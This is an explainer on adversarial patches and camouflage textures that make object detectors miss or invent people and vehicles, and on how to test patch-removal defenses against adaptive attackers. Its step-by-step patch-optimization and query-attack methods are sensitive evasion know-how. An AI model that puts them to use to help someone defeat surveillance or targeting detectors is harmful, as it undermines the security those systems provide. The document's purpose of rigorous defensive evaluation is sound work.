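# Testing adversarial patch defenses for object detectors against adaptive attackers

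## How adversarial patches fool object detectors

An adversarial patch is a pattern printed on a limited area, such as a sticker or a square of cardboard, that makes an object detector fail on the object carrying it. An object detector is a neural network that takes a photograph or video frame and lists the objects in it and their positions. Security cameras use detectors to raise an alarm when a person comes into view, and targeting systems use them to pick out vehicles. A human observer sees a person holding a gaudy square, but the detector misses the person because an attacker has computed the pattern, pixel by pixel, to cause that failure.

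Patch attacks on detectors date from about 2018, and defenses soon followed. Some find the patch and blank it out, others retrain the detector, and a few come with a proof of robustness. Most appear to work well in the papers that introduce them, but how far those results can be trusted depends on how the testers made their patches and what they counted as a miss.

### What a detector outputs

YOLOv2, the detector that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), finds and classifies objects in one pass. It reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser in each dimension and makes five predictions in every cell. Each prediction consists of a box (centre, width and height), an objectness score (the estimated probability that the box contains any object), and a score for each class, such as person, car or dog. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore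 yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain no object. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify them. The number of regions is larger, about 20,000 per image according to Liu, Yang and colleagues in *DPATCH* (2018).

The detector filters these candidate boxes in two steps. Thresholding removes every box whose confidence, computed from the objectness and class scores, is too low. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping only the most confident box where several overlap heavily.

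Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. Thys and colleagues set it at 0.4, while *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used 0.5 for YOLOv2 and 0.75 for Faster R-CNN. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but raises more false alarms. The threshold also determines how hard the attack is, because a patch hides its wearer once every box around that person scores below it.

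### AP50 on a small example

Researchers usually score detectors by AP50, the average precision when a predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real object's box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a test set contains four people and the detector returns five boxes. The scorer sorts the boxes by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of the four people found so far).

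| Confidence | IoU with a person | Counts as | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | correct | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | correct | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | false | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | correct | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.35 | 0.44 | false | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each correct box adds a quarter of the recall axis at the precision reached in its row, and the person never correctly found adds nothing. So AP50 = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.6875, or about 69%. (Implementations differ a little in how they smooth the curve, which makes no difference here.)

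Suppose the first person now picks up a patch and the confidence of their box falls from 0.95 to 0.30. The box drops to the bottom of the list, and the precisions at the three correct boxes become 1, 2/3 and 3/5. AP50 falls by only 12 points, to about 57%, but at an operating threshold of 0.5 the person no longer appears on the operator's screen. AP50 combines results across all confidence thresholds, while a fielded detector runs at one, so anyone deciding whether to accept a system also needs the miss rate at that threshold.

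The bottom row of the table can mislead for a different reason. The detector did put a box on the fourth person, but the box fit badly, so the scoring rule counts it as a miss. A guard watching the screen would probably have noticed the box.

### Making a patch

The procedure of Thys and colleagues is still the basic one:

1. The attacker runs the detector over a collection of photographs and keeps the boxes it draws around people. Nobody has to label anything by hand, so footage from the very site under attack will do.
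2. The attacker pastes the current patch, which starts out as random pixels, at a fixed spot relative to each box.
3. Each pasted copy gets its own random changes: a rotation of up to 20 degrees either way, a different size, more or less brightness and contrast, some added noise.
4. The detector processes the altered images, and the attacker records how strongly it still responds to the people in them.
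5. Backpropagation, the same calculation that trains a neural network, gives the direction in which each pixel of the patch should move to lower that response. The attacker moves the pixels a little, leaves the detector's own weights alone, and starts again with other images and other random changes.

In symbols, and close to the form that Zheng, Sun and colleagues give in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the attacker looks for the patch

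$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,s\big(A(x,\delta,t)\big)\,\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

Here δ is the patch, x is a training image and t is a random transformation. A(x, δ, t) is the image after the attacker transforms the patch and pastes it in. The function s is the detector's score for the object the attacker wants to hide, and the expectation E averages this score over images and transformations.

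TV is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a plain grey square and very large for fine speckle, so penalizing it pushes the optimizer towards smooth blotches of colour that a printer and a camera can reproduce. The weight λ sets how much attack strength the attacker gives up for smoothness. Many attacks add another term that keeps the patch to printable colours.

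This recipe is still in use. *AdvScene* (2026) lists random transformations, total variation and a printability term as the common means of making patches robust. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines average object confidence with total variation and attacks two detectors at once.

The choice of s strongly affects how well the patch works. Thys and colleagues tried three versions on INRIA Person, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, and measured how many of the detector's original detections remained. Minimizing the class score for "person" left 77.58% of them, partly because the optimizer tended to make the detector assign the person to another class; one patch whose s included the class score looked like a teddy bear. Minimizing the class score times objectness left 39.31%. Minimizing objectness alone worked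 best, leaving 26.46%.

They also pasted on a patch of random noise, which left 87.14%. This control matters for interpreting any result in this field, because about 13 points of the loss come from covering part of a person with a busy square and only the rest from the optimized pattern.

### Expectation over transformation

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this averaging over t, called expectation over transformation. Earlier adversarial images tended to stop working when photographed from a slightly different angle or in different light, which gave some reason to think that real systems were safe. With expectation over transformation, the attacker chooses a distribution of transformations, such as changes in angle and lighting, and optimizes the average result over them. The attacker can't compute that average exactly, so they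 sample new transformations at every step and follow the gradient for those.

A computed surface pattern can also make an image classifier (a network that gives one label to a whole picture) mislabel a real object. Researchers 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2.

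Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally has to be stronger to work across a wider range of transformations. An attacker with a patch of fixed size therefore has to choose which distances, angles and lighting conditions to cover, and the patch may work poorly outside that range.

An adversarial pattern on clothing can lose most of its effect if it is optimized without simulating how the cloth stretches and folds. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, printed one set of clothing optimized with this simulation and one without. Against Faster R-CNN, the first set succeeded in 85.94% of cases and the second in 19.27%. A tester who skips the simulation will see a defense do well and may credit the defense for failures caused by a weak patch.

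### Hiding and appearing attacks

The objective above describes a hiding attack, in which the detector misses an object that is present. An appearing attack raises the score of a chosen class at the patch until the detector reports an object that does not exist. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a creating attack and describes how each type could affect a surveillance system. A patch on clothing could keep a prohibited person from being recognized at an airport. A patch on a billboard could be detected as a suspect vehicle and draw guards away from a real event.

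Hiding and appearing attacks need separate measurements because a defense may well be better against one than the other. A good score against hiding attacks doesn't show whether the defense prevents false targets. Ma and colleagues score their defense by average precision under hiding attacks and by the attacker's success rate under appearing attacks.

### Four attacks, and the step from patches to textures

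DPatch, by Liu and colleagues, was the first patch attack on object detectors. An earlier patch from Google could make a classifier label almost any picture a toaster, but it did not fool Faster R-CNN, because a detector examines thousands of regions and the patch influenced too few of them. Liu and colleagues trained their patch on box positions and class labels together. They digitally pasted it, a square of 40 by 40 pixels by default, into the top left corner of the image, away from the objects.

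In the targeted version of the attack, the detector labels the patch as a chosen object, such as a television, and detects nothing else. This lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision over 20 object classes from 75.10% to 0.98%, while an untargeted version lowered it to 2.90%. A patch trained on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 1.72%, so the attacker did not need to train the patch on the detector under attack.

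The patch by Thys and colleagues, usually called AdvPatch, moved the attack onto the object. It is a cardboard square of about 40 cm that a person holds in front of the body. One pattern had to work on all people, who vary much more than the stop signs used in earlier physical attacks. The percentages above come from pasting the patch into images digitally. The evidence for the printed version is video footage, in which it worked quite well provided the person held it in the right place. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

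Flat patches work less well when the wearer turns, because a camera viewing them from the side sees only a distorted part of the pattern. Printing many copies over a garment is of limited help, since the camera then sees pieces of several copies. Hu and colleagues measured this in their 2022 work on the AdvTexture attack. The intact AdvPatch lowered YOLOv2's average precision to 0.352, but a patch-sized piece taken at random from a sheet tiled with AdvPatch lowered it only to 0.827.

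AdvTexture is an adversarial texture, a pattern that covers most of an object's surface. It was optimized so that any piece of cloth with this pattern works as an attack. The method trains a generator that can produce cloth of any size, then searches for a small unit that repeats without a seam. A random piece of the resulting texture scored 0.362, nearly as strong as the intact AdvPatch.

They then had clothes tailored from printed polyester and filmed three people wearing them, turning slowly two metres from the camera. The dress hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 89.3% of frames, the T-shirt in 77.1% and the skirt in 28.7%, averaged over confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. Clothing with random colours hid its wearer in about 9%. The area of cloth clearly matters a lot, and the attack was also weaker from the side, where less cloth faces the camera.

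AdvCaT, the 2023 attack from the comparison of clothing with and without simulated folds, makes the texture look like ordinary camouflage. Hu and colleagues restricted the pattern to a few camouflage colours and optimized the shapes of the blotches on a 3D model of a dressed person. Random camouflage clothing never hid anyone in the physical test, so the 85.94% is due to the optimized pattern, not to camouflage itself.

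The same work shows that badly fitting boxes can inflate published success rates. On rendered images, AdvTexture beat Faster R-CNN 99.98% of the time under the usual rule that a detection needs an IoU of 0.5. When an IoU of 0.01 was enough, its success rate fell to 1.44%, because the detector was still drawing boxes on almost all of these people. AdvCaT's rate fell only from 99.52% to 95.18%, so the detector usually failed to draw even a badly fitting box.

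DPatch is now rarely used, but the other three attacks are still standard tests. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran all three against an undefended Faster R-CNN in *PBCAT*. AdvPatch lowered its AP50 from 96.2% to 37.3% on the INRIA photographs. On rendered images of clothed people, AdvTexture lowered it from 86.4% to 0.2% and AdvCaT lowered it to 0.3%, though ill-fitting boxes may again account for part of the AdvTexture drop. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) use the same three attacks in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, and the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues includes AdvPatch and AdvTexture among its 13 attacks.

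### Why old patches are a weak test

All these names refer both to procedures and to particular printed patterns, and what a test shows depends on which of the two it uses. A patch is optimized against a specific detector. If a defense D is added in front of that detector, the attacker's objective becomes minimizing s(D(A(x, δ, t))). The failure of a patch optimized without D shows only that this one pattern fails, and another might still succeed.

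Reusing an old patch is a non-adaptive attack. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defense works and repeats the whole patch-making procedure with the defense included. Ma and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who has the detector's weights and knows the defense but cannot alter either.

Zhang and colleagues note that NAPGuard, a defense that uses a network to detect patches, is less effective against patches crafted to evade it than against non-adaptive ones. Retraining a detector on known patches doesn't fully protect it against new ones either. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes a cat-and-mouse experiment in which YOLOv10 was hardened against one generation of patches and then tested against the next. Hardening improved the detector's performance against newly optimized patches, but not to the level measured with a plain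 grey patch. Old patches are still useful as a quick first test, because a defense that fails against them needs no further testing.

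## Deciding which attacker the test should represent

Before running any attack, the tester has to decide what the imagined attacker wants, knows and can carry. A detector that copes with a passer-by in a novelty shirt may fail against an army that has recovered a drone running the same detector. A strict test might give the attacker full knowledge of the system, a large surface and a free choice of colours. It finds more weaknesses, but a buyer may then reject a useful system over an attack that nobody could carry out. With a loose test, the buyer may accept a system that a realistic attack can defeat, and may discover this only after the system is in use.

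### What the attacker wants

Besides hiding an object or making the detector report one that isn't there, an attacker can make it mislabel a real object. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count an attack on a person as successful if the detector reports nothing there or reports something other than a person. This criterion suits an alarm that reacts only to people, because a mislabelled intruder won't trigger it. It is less suitable for a system that shows an operator every box, because the operator can still see a truck that is labelled as a bus. The strict choice is to count mislabelling as a miss, and the tester should depart from it only if someone actually looks at all the boxes.

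Appearing attacks, which make the detector report false targets, belong in the test wherever a false target would do harm. Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. If a person checks every detection before the system acts on it, a false target mostly wastes that person's time, and the tester can give these attacks less weight.

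The tester also has to decide how long the object must stay hidden. Most papers measure success on single images or frames. A pattern that hides its wearer in 90% of frames still lets the detector find them in about three of every 30 frames, which is roughly one second of video. If the camera raises an alarm after a single detection, the tester should measure how often the wearer stays hidden for a whole pass through its view, as well as the share of frames. The attacker's job is easier against a drone that films a road only briefly.

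### What the attacker knows

The least informed attacker knows nothing about the detector and paints on a pattern that looks confusing. The most informed attacker has the detector's weights and knows how the defense works. Between them are attackers who can send images to the system and read its scores, who have a similar model, or who have the detector but not its defense.

Score queries can replace the weights. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, describe an attack called PatchBandit that uses only the boxes, labels and confidences a detector returns. It works in rounds:

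1. The attacker lays a grid over the image and picks a spot for the patch. The choice favours the kinds of spot that have worked so far, with some randomness so that others get a try.
2. The attacker makes a batch of randomly altered copies of the patch and queries the detector with each one.
3. The attacker moves the patch's pixels towards the copies that lowered the score most. This approximates the gradient that backpropagation would have given.
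4. If several rounds bring no improvement, the attacker enlarges the patch and carries on.

An attack succeeds if the confidence of the image's original top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. Median patch area was 8.3% on YOLOv5 and YOLOS and 0.9% on Faster R-CNN.

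The number of queries needed is less clear. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report a median of 1,079 queries on YOLOv5 in one place and 49 in another. For Faster R-CNN, the two figures are 177 and 8. The larger figure is about 22 times the smaller for both detectors, so the smaller figures probably count rounds, each with a batch of queries. A tester should plan for the larger figures.

These results come from undefended detectors, and the attack makes a new patch for every image, whereas someone walking past a camera has to use the same patch throughout. The printed trial consists of four photographs of bottles, taken from 40 to 54 cm away. In two of them, YOLOv5 misclassified the bottle as a chair or a television. In the other two, which show bottles the patch was not made for, it still detected a bottle but put the box in the wrong place. PatchBandit is therefore good evidence that an attacker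 does not need the detector's weights, but weak evidence about printed patches.

Another reason to include query attacks in the test is that the attacker can optimize against a defense without knowing it exists. When a defense sits in front of the detector, the scores the attacker gets back already include its effect.

Many systems never show their scores, which is the argument for leaving queries out of the test. A roadside camera, for example, may reveal only whether it kept a photograph, and only much later. But an attacker who buys the same camera, or recovers a drone that came down in enemy territory, may be able to query that copy for as long as they like. The tester should consider access to every copy of the system, not only the one the buyer will install.

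An attacker without any access to the target detector can still optimize a pattern against a public one and hope that it transfers. Yan and colleagues optimized clothing on Faster R-CNN and tested it on eight detectors, using rendered images of people in many poses. The clothing hid its wearer from Faster R-CNN in 93% of cases, from YOLOv8 in 66% and from YOLOv3 in 40%. Optimizing on YOLOv8 instead raised success against YOLOv8 to 67%, so knowing the target gained the attacker less than one percentage point.

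Transfer also depends heavily on the substitute. Against YOLOv9, clothing made using Faster R-CNN succeeded in 56% of cases, and clothing made using YOLOv8 in 14%. A low success rate with one substitute is therefore weak evidence of how an attacker using another would do, so it makes more sense to try several and report the highest success rate.

Few real attackers will have the weights, which is a reason not to give the test attacker full access. But weights and designs leak, and a defense that works only while it is secret may stop working without anyone noticing. Full access also makes testing easier, because the vendor can give the tester the weights, and the tester can then compute exact gradients instead of making thousands of queries per patch.

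Giving the attacker the detector but not the defense makes for a non-adaptive test, which is useful only as a first check.

### Surface, size and number of patches

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) shows that the same kind of pattern can be nearly harmless on a flat patch and very effective on clothing. The patterns look like the angular "splinter" camouflage some armies use. The method scatters 256 points over a square, assigns each a colour from a fixed palette, and gives every pixel the colour of the nearest point. The optimizer can move the points but can't change their colours.

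The researchers compared each optimized pattern with random patterns in the same colours. They measured average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which requires tighter boxes than AP50.

| Where the pattern goes | Random pattern | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Flat patch pasted onto people in photographs | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.42 |
| All the clothing of rendered people | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.29 |

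Area explains part of the difference, but the attacker also has to optimize the pattern for the surface it will appear on. When the researchers dressed the rendered people in patterns they had optimized as flat patches, average precision fell by only 0.06 to 0.08 compared with random patterns. A tester therefore can't simulate an attacker wearing adversarial clothing by printing an old patch on a shirt.

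A clothing attack that works in one group's physical test can do much worse in another group's test. AdvCaT did well against Faster R-CNN in the physical test by Hu and colleagues, but succeeded in under 4% of cases when Yan and colleagues ran it on their own rendered people. The two set-ups differ too much to tell which result is right. Testers who use a published attack should first check that it works on the undefended detector, in the poses and at the distances of the planned test.

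For drones, those conditions include height. Yan and colleagues varied the size of the person during optimization. Without this step, the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN dropped from 93% to 59%. They placed the simulated camera only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the rendered results don't cover a drone directly overhead. They also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and had a drone film one person wearing them. The pattern still worked on several detectors outdoors, though one wearer is a small sample.

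On vehicles, too, whole-surface patterns reduce detection accuracy far more than patches do. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a photograph. The generator keeps the vehicle's light and dark areas, takes colours and textures from the surroundings, and lowers the detector's confidence. Across two detectors and two sets of photographs, one of them aerial, AP50 fell from 86–98% to 11–28%. Two patch attacks on the same photographs left it at 74% or more. On detectors not used to train the generator, the repainted vehicles still lowered AP50 to 11–40%.

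But the generator repaints the vehicle for every photograph, while a real truck has the same paint in all of them. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape or how it looks from other angles. In their physical test, the detector's confidence clearly dropped, but they photographed 3D-printed models with the camouflage projected onto them, which is quite different from photographing a painted truck on a road.

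A tester can reasonably leave out whole-surface patterns if the people or vehicles in view can't change their appearance, for example when everyone wears an issued uniform. Flat decals are harder to exclude, since anyone can carry one. Background patterns, like the corner patch in DPatch, matter when the attacker controls part of the scene, such as a wall beside a gate. They matter much less for a detector on a moving drone, which may never have the wall in view.

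A patch size given as a percentage is hard to interpret unless the tester states what it is a percentage of. PatchBandit's 8.3% is a share of the whole image, since it matches a 120-by-120-pixel square in a 416-by-416 frame, and its other sizes fit the same frame. If a person's bounding box in that frame measures 150 by 300 pixels, the same square covers about a third of it. A patch that large can hide someone partly by blocking the detector's view of them, and the main comparison by MohajerAnsari and colleagues has no size-matched control for this effect. For an acceptance test, the patch's share of the object is a more useful measure, along with its size in centimetres.

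Larger patches help the attacker, but with diminishing returns. With an 80-pixel patch, PatchBandit succeeded on 48% of images against YOLOv5. At 160 pixels, four times the area, it succeeded on 71%. A strict test uses the largest patch that a person could carry or a vehicle could bear without being stopped. Copying a size from earlier papers is looser, and it makes results comparable but does not account for the site.

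The attacks from 2026 described here use either one patch or one continuous pattern, so they don't show how much more effective several separate patches would be. An attacker could wear one patch on the chest and another on the back, and a defense that looks for a single suspicious region could miss the second. Testing two or three patches takes little effort. The number of patches also determines which proofs are relevant, since a certificate holds only for patches up to a stated size and number.

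### Whether the pattern must fool people too

Requiring the patch to look natural limits the attacker to certain colours and shapes, which usually weakens the attack. The requirement makes sense if guards or soldiers are also watching the scene directly. It makes less sense if people only look where the detector has drawn a box, because they may never see a patch that prevents the box, even a gaudy one.

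An attack with restricted colours can still work, as the splinter patterns on clothing demonstrate, but it is more sensitive to colour changes. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, repainting an optimized pattern in another palette removed nearly all of its effect, and changing a single colour could weaken the attack by up to 0.17 in average precision. The tester therefore has to check printed colours against the intended ones.

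Claims that a pattern also fools people need separate evidence, and the 2026 papers have little. Fang and colleagues asked participants which of three methods best matched the vehicle to a reference area. Participants chose the new method in 53% of cases when the reference was the immediate surroundings and 85% when it was typical features of the scene, but they were not asked to find the vehicle. Yan and colleagues write that their clothing reduces detection by humans, but they measured a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64% to 75%. If human observers matter to the buyer, the tester should time how long people take to spot the target in the footage.

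### Painted trucks in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks with zebra stripes, which they said were meant to confuse Ukrainian drones' automatic tracking (Modern Ghana, *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, 2026). *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two schemes on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with broad, mostly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. The white paint runs over most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tires.

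Two experts who spoke to RFE/RL thought the paint could work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy said that patterns missing from a drone's training data would certainly affect its detector. He explained that military developers deliberately keep their detectors narrow, because a system trained on military buses must not start picking out school buses. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the detector learned from. He also expected any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. The Ukrainians would need to retrain on thousands of images of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the paint.

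We don't know whether the paint has saved any trucks. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defense-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that "we are continuously adapting too", but would not discuss specifics. A Ukrainian drone commander quoted by UNITED24 Media said that the paint would not prevent strikes, but he would have good reason to say so even if it did. None of these accounts includes detection rates for painted and unpainted trucks. In October, Maurin (2026), who runs a company that makes decoys, still described the effect of deception on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result" in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*.

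Human review makes the paint's effect harder to judge. Brave1's spokesperson said that a human authorizes every strike, and Humphreys noted that people can easily see through the disguise. The paint might still help if it keeps a truck from being flagged in the first place. It could also backfire, because a drone could learn to look for the pattern, which Newdick points out is unlike anything else on the battlefield. Newdick adds that infrared sensors may not be affected.

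The published descriptions describe white paint over a dark truck and give no sign that anyone computed the pattern against a detector, so the trucks are a different test from adversarial camouflage. In the Fraunhofer experiment, the detector did much better on people in random patterns than on people in optimized patterns of the same colours. However, that detector was trained on a broad collection of everyday photographs, and random paint may more easily disrupt a detector trained on a narrow set of military images. Retraining on painted trucks should help against stripes, but an attacker who optimizes can rerun the optimization against the retrained detector.

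### A car wrap and a shirt

Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project shows how far success on one's own computer is from success against a fielded camera. He had run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). In August 2026 he said that a wrapped Toyota Yaris had proved the pattern effective against a licence plate camera made by Flock. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports, however, that the camera still detected the car when only the body was wrapped, and failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too. Without a test in which plain material covers the same areas, nobody can tell how much the pattern contributed.

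The artist Simon Weckert designed the pattern on his shirt by repeatedly changing it and testing it against his own copy of YOLO. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports that when he held the shirt up in front of a demonstration camera, the box around him disappeared. Weckert says he can't promise it works on the Berlin police cameras that prompted the project, because the police won't say which software they run. He plans a new pattern for each version of YOLO.

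Testers should account for attackers who may have stronger patterns than the public examples. *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) reports that Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train on them.

### Four attackers to rule out

A buyer can rule out an attacker by showing that the attacker cannot get the access they need or that the attack fails. The table gives the evidence for each case. Which rows a contract should cover depends on where the system will be used.

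| Attacker | What they have | What such attackers have achieved | Evidence needed to rule them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improviser | Paint or a bought garment, no knowledge of the detector | Striped trucks in Ukraine, with no published detection rates | Miss rates at the operating threshold for plain and painted versions of the same object, using several patterns kept out of training |
| Outsider with public models | Similar detectors and a computer | 14% to 96% success on other detectors (Yan and colleagues, rendered images) | Low miss rates against patterns optimized on several different public detectors, with the worst result reported |
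| Outsider with score queries | Boxes and confidences from the system or a copy of it | 77.5% success on undefended YOLOv5, with a new digital patch for each image (MohajerAnsari and colleagues) | Proof that nobody can get scores even from a bought or captured copy, or a query attack on the complete defended system that fails after many thousands of queries per patch |
| Fully informed attacker | Weights, code and knowledge of the defense | 93% success on Faster R-CNN with known weights and no defense (Yan and colleagues, rendered images) | Failed adaptive attacks by a capable team that had the weights and the defense, or a certificate that covers the patch sizes and numbers in question; a promise of secrecy is not enough |

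## Defenses that find the patch and remove it

The largest family of defenses leaves the object detector as it is and edits each image first. A program marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, blackens, blurs or repaints them, and passes the result to the ordinary detector. If M is the mask (1 for a suspicious pixel, 0 for any other) and r is the replacement content, the detector receives

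$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot r$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Setting r to zero paints the marked area black.

A buyer can usually add a patch-removal defense to a detector they already own. Removing a patch can also improve detection of objects that the patch doesn't touch. Liu, Levine and colleagues point out in *Segment and Complete* (2021) that detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, so a patch can disturb results in distant parts of the image.

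These defenses differ mainly in how they compute M. The nine described below are the empirical defenses in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark.

### Pixels that are too sharp or too varied

Patches tend to have more hard edges than the scene around them. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, turned this observation into a defense known as LGS:

1. The program computes how steeply the image changes at each pixel, horizontally and vertically, and combines the two into one number g. It rescales g so that the sharpest spot in the image scores 1 and the flattest scores 0.
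2. It divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and ignores every block whose average is 0.1 or less.
3. In the remaining blocks, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, or by zero if that number is negative.

Despite the name, the last step darkens pixels more than it smooths them. With λ at 2.3, any pixel with g above 0.43 in a marked block turns black. A larger λ removes more of the patch but also more of the scene. Naseer and colleagues tested LGS on an image classifier, not on a detector. Raising λ from 1.5 to 2.3 increased accuracy under a patch covering 4% of the image from 55.67% to 69.37%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 72.72% to 71.05%.

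LGS assumes that a patch contains sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. A smooth patch violates this assumption, and the standard method for making patches already penalizes such changes. Zheng and colleagues judged the original darkening in LGS too weak against such patches and replaced it with the same fill they used for other defenses, so their LGS scores are for a modified version.

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for varied pixel values instead of sharp edges. Their measure is Shannon entropy,

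$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where p_i is the share of pixels in a small window that have the value i. A window of a single grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that contains all 256 grey levels equally often has 8 bits. In crops of 50 by 50 pixels, patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than natural images, although the two ranges overlapped a little.

Jedi slides a window across the image to build an entropy map and keeps the areas above a threshold. The threshold depends partly on the image, because a forest has higher entropy than a clear sky. Jedi then discards small scattered areas, which usually come from ordinary edges. An autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input from a compressed version, expands the remaining fragments into a complete patch shape. Jedi then repaints that shape from its border inwards, using nearby pixels.

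Entropy ignores how pixels are arranged, so Jedi, which measures entropy, and LGS, which measures gradients, can miss different patches. A smooth ramp from black to white has high entropy but no sharp edges, while a black-and-white checkerboard has many sharp edges but an entropy of only 1 bit.

Jedi works less well on busy scenes. On indoor images from the CASIA dataset, it raised average precision under attack from 39.60% to 88.21%, close to the 91.47% without a patch. On the outdoor INRIA photographs, it raised it only from 12.17% to 28.03%, compared with 53.22% without a patch.

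### Unusual activity inside the detector

*Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) presents Z-Mask, which examines the values that the detector's layers compute. Its premise is that a patch strong enough to change the output must push some of these values far outside their usual range.

The defender first runs 500 clean images through the detector and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel. For a new image, Z-Mask computes z = (h − μ)/σ for every value h in the chosen layers. If a channel averages 2 on clean images with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 gives z = 8. Isolated high values are common, so Z-Mask averages z over large windows and then over smaller ones, which leaves only areas where neighbouring values are high too.

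Layers near the input locate unusual activity accurately, but they also respond to harmless objects. Deeper layers respond more selectively to patches, but their maps are coarse. Z-Mask uses the map from the deeper layers to choose a region and the map from the shallower layers to outline it. It applies the mask only if the activity inside is strong enough, so most clean images should pass through unchanged.

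Rossolini and colleagues' tests of Z-Mask included a control, a patch of random pixels the same size as the adversarial patch. On a large set of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN's mean average precision was 0.357 without a patch and 0.164 with a large adversarial patch. Z-Mask raised precision under attack to 0.300. With the random patch and no defense, precision was 0.308. Z-Mask therefore removed nearly all of the adversarial pattern's effect, and most of the remaining loss came from covering part of the picture. A tester should judge a removal defense against a control patch of the same size, because no mask can reveal what is behind a patch.

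The method needs new statistics and a new choice of layers for each detector. Rossolini and colleagues designed it for convolutional networks and acknowledge that they don't know why some layers react to patches more than others, so it may not work on transformer-based detectors.

### Networks trained to recognize patches

Another approach is to train a neural network to recognize patches from many examples. SAC, the defense in *Segment and Complete*, uses a segmenter, a network that estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 55,000 images with patches made to attack the object detector. They then attacked the segmenter itself by computing patches it would miss, and trained it on those as well.

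Even a good segmenter may miss part of a patch, so SAC adds a step called shape completion. It assumes that the patch is a square of one of several sizes and tries every position. If a square and the segmenter's mask differ by no more than a set fraction of the square's area, SAC blacks out the whole square.

Suppose the patch measures 100 by 100 pixels and the segmenter finds 8,500 of its 10,000 pixels, but also marks 300 pixels elsewhere. The segmenter's mask then differs from the true patch mask at 1,500 + 300 = 1,800 pixels, or 18% of the patch's area. With a tolerance of 20%, SAC covers the entire patch. It also covers any slightly shifted squares that fall within the tolerance, so the final mask may be somewhat too large.

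Liu and colleagues prove that this step always covers the whole patch if the segmenter's error is within the tolerance and the assumed shape and size are right. But the error on a new patch isn't guaranteed to be within the tolerance, and if the segmenter marks nothing, this step has nothing to complete. SAC is therefore still an empirical defense. When the patch's shape is unknown, SAC keeps the segmenter's own mask alongside the completed squares.

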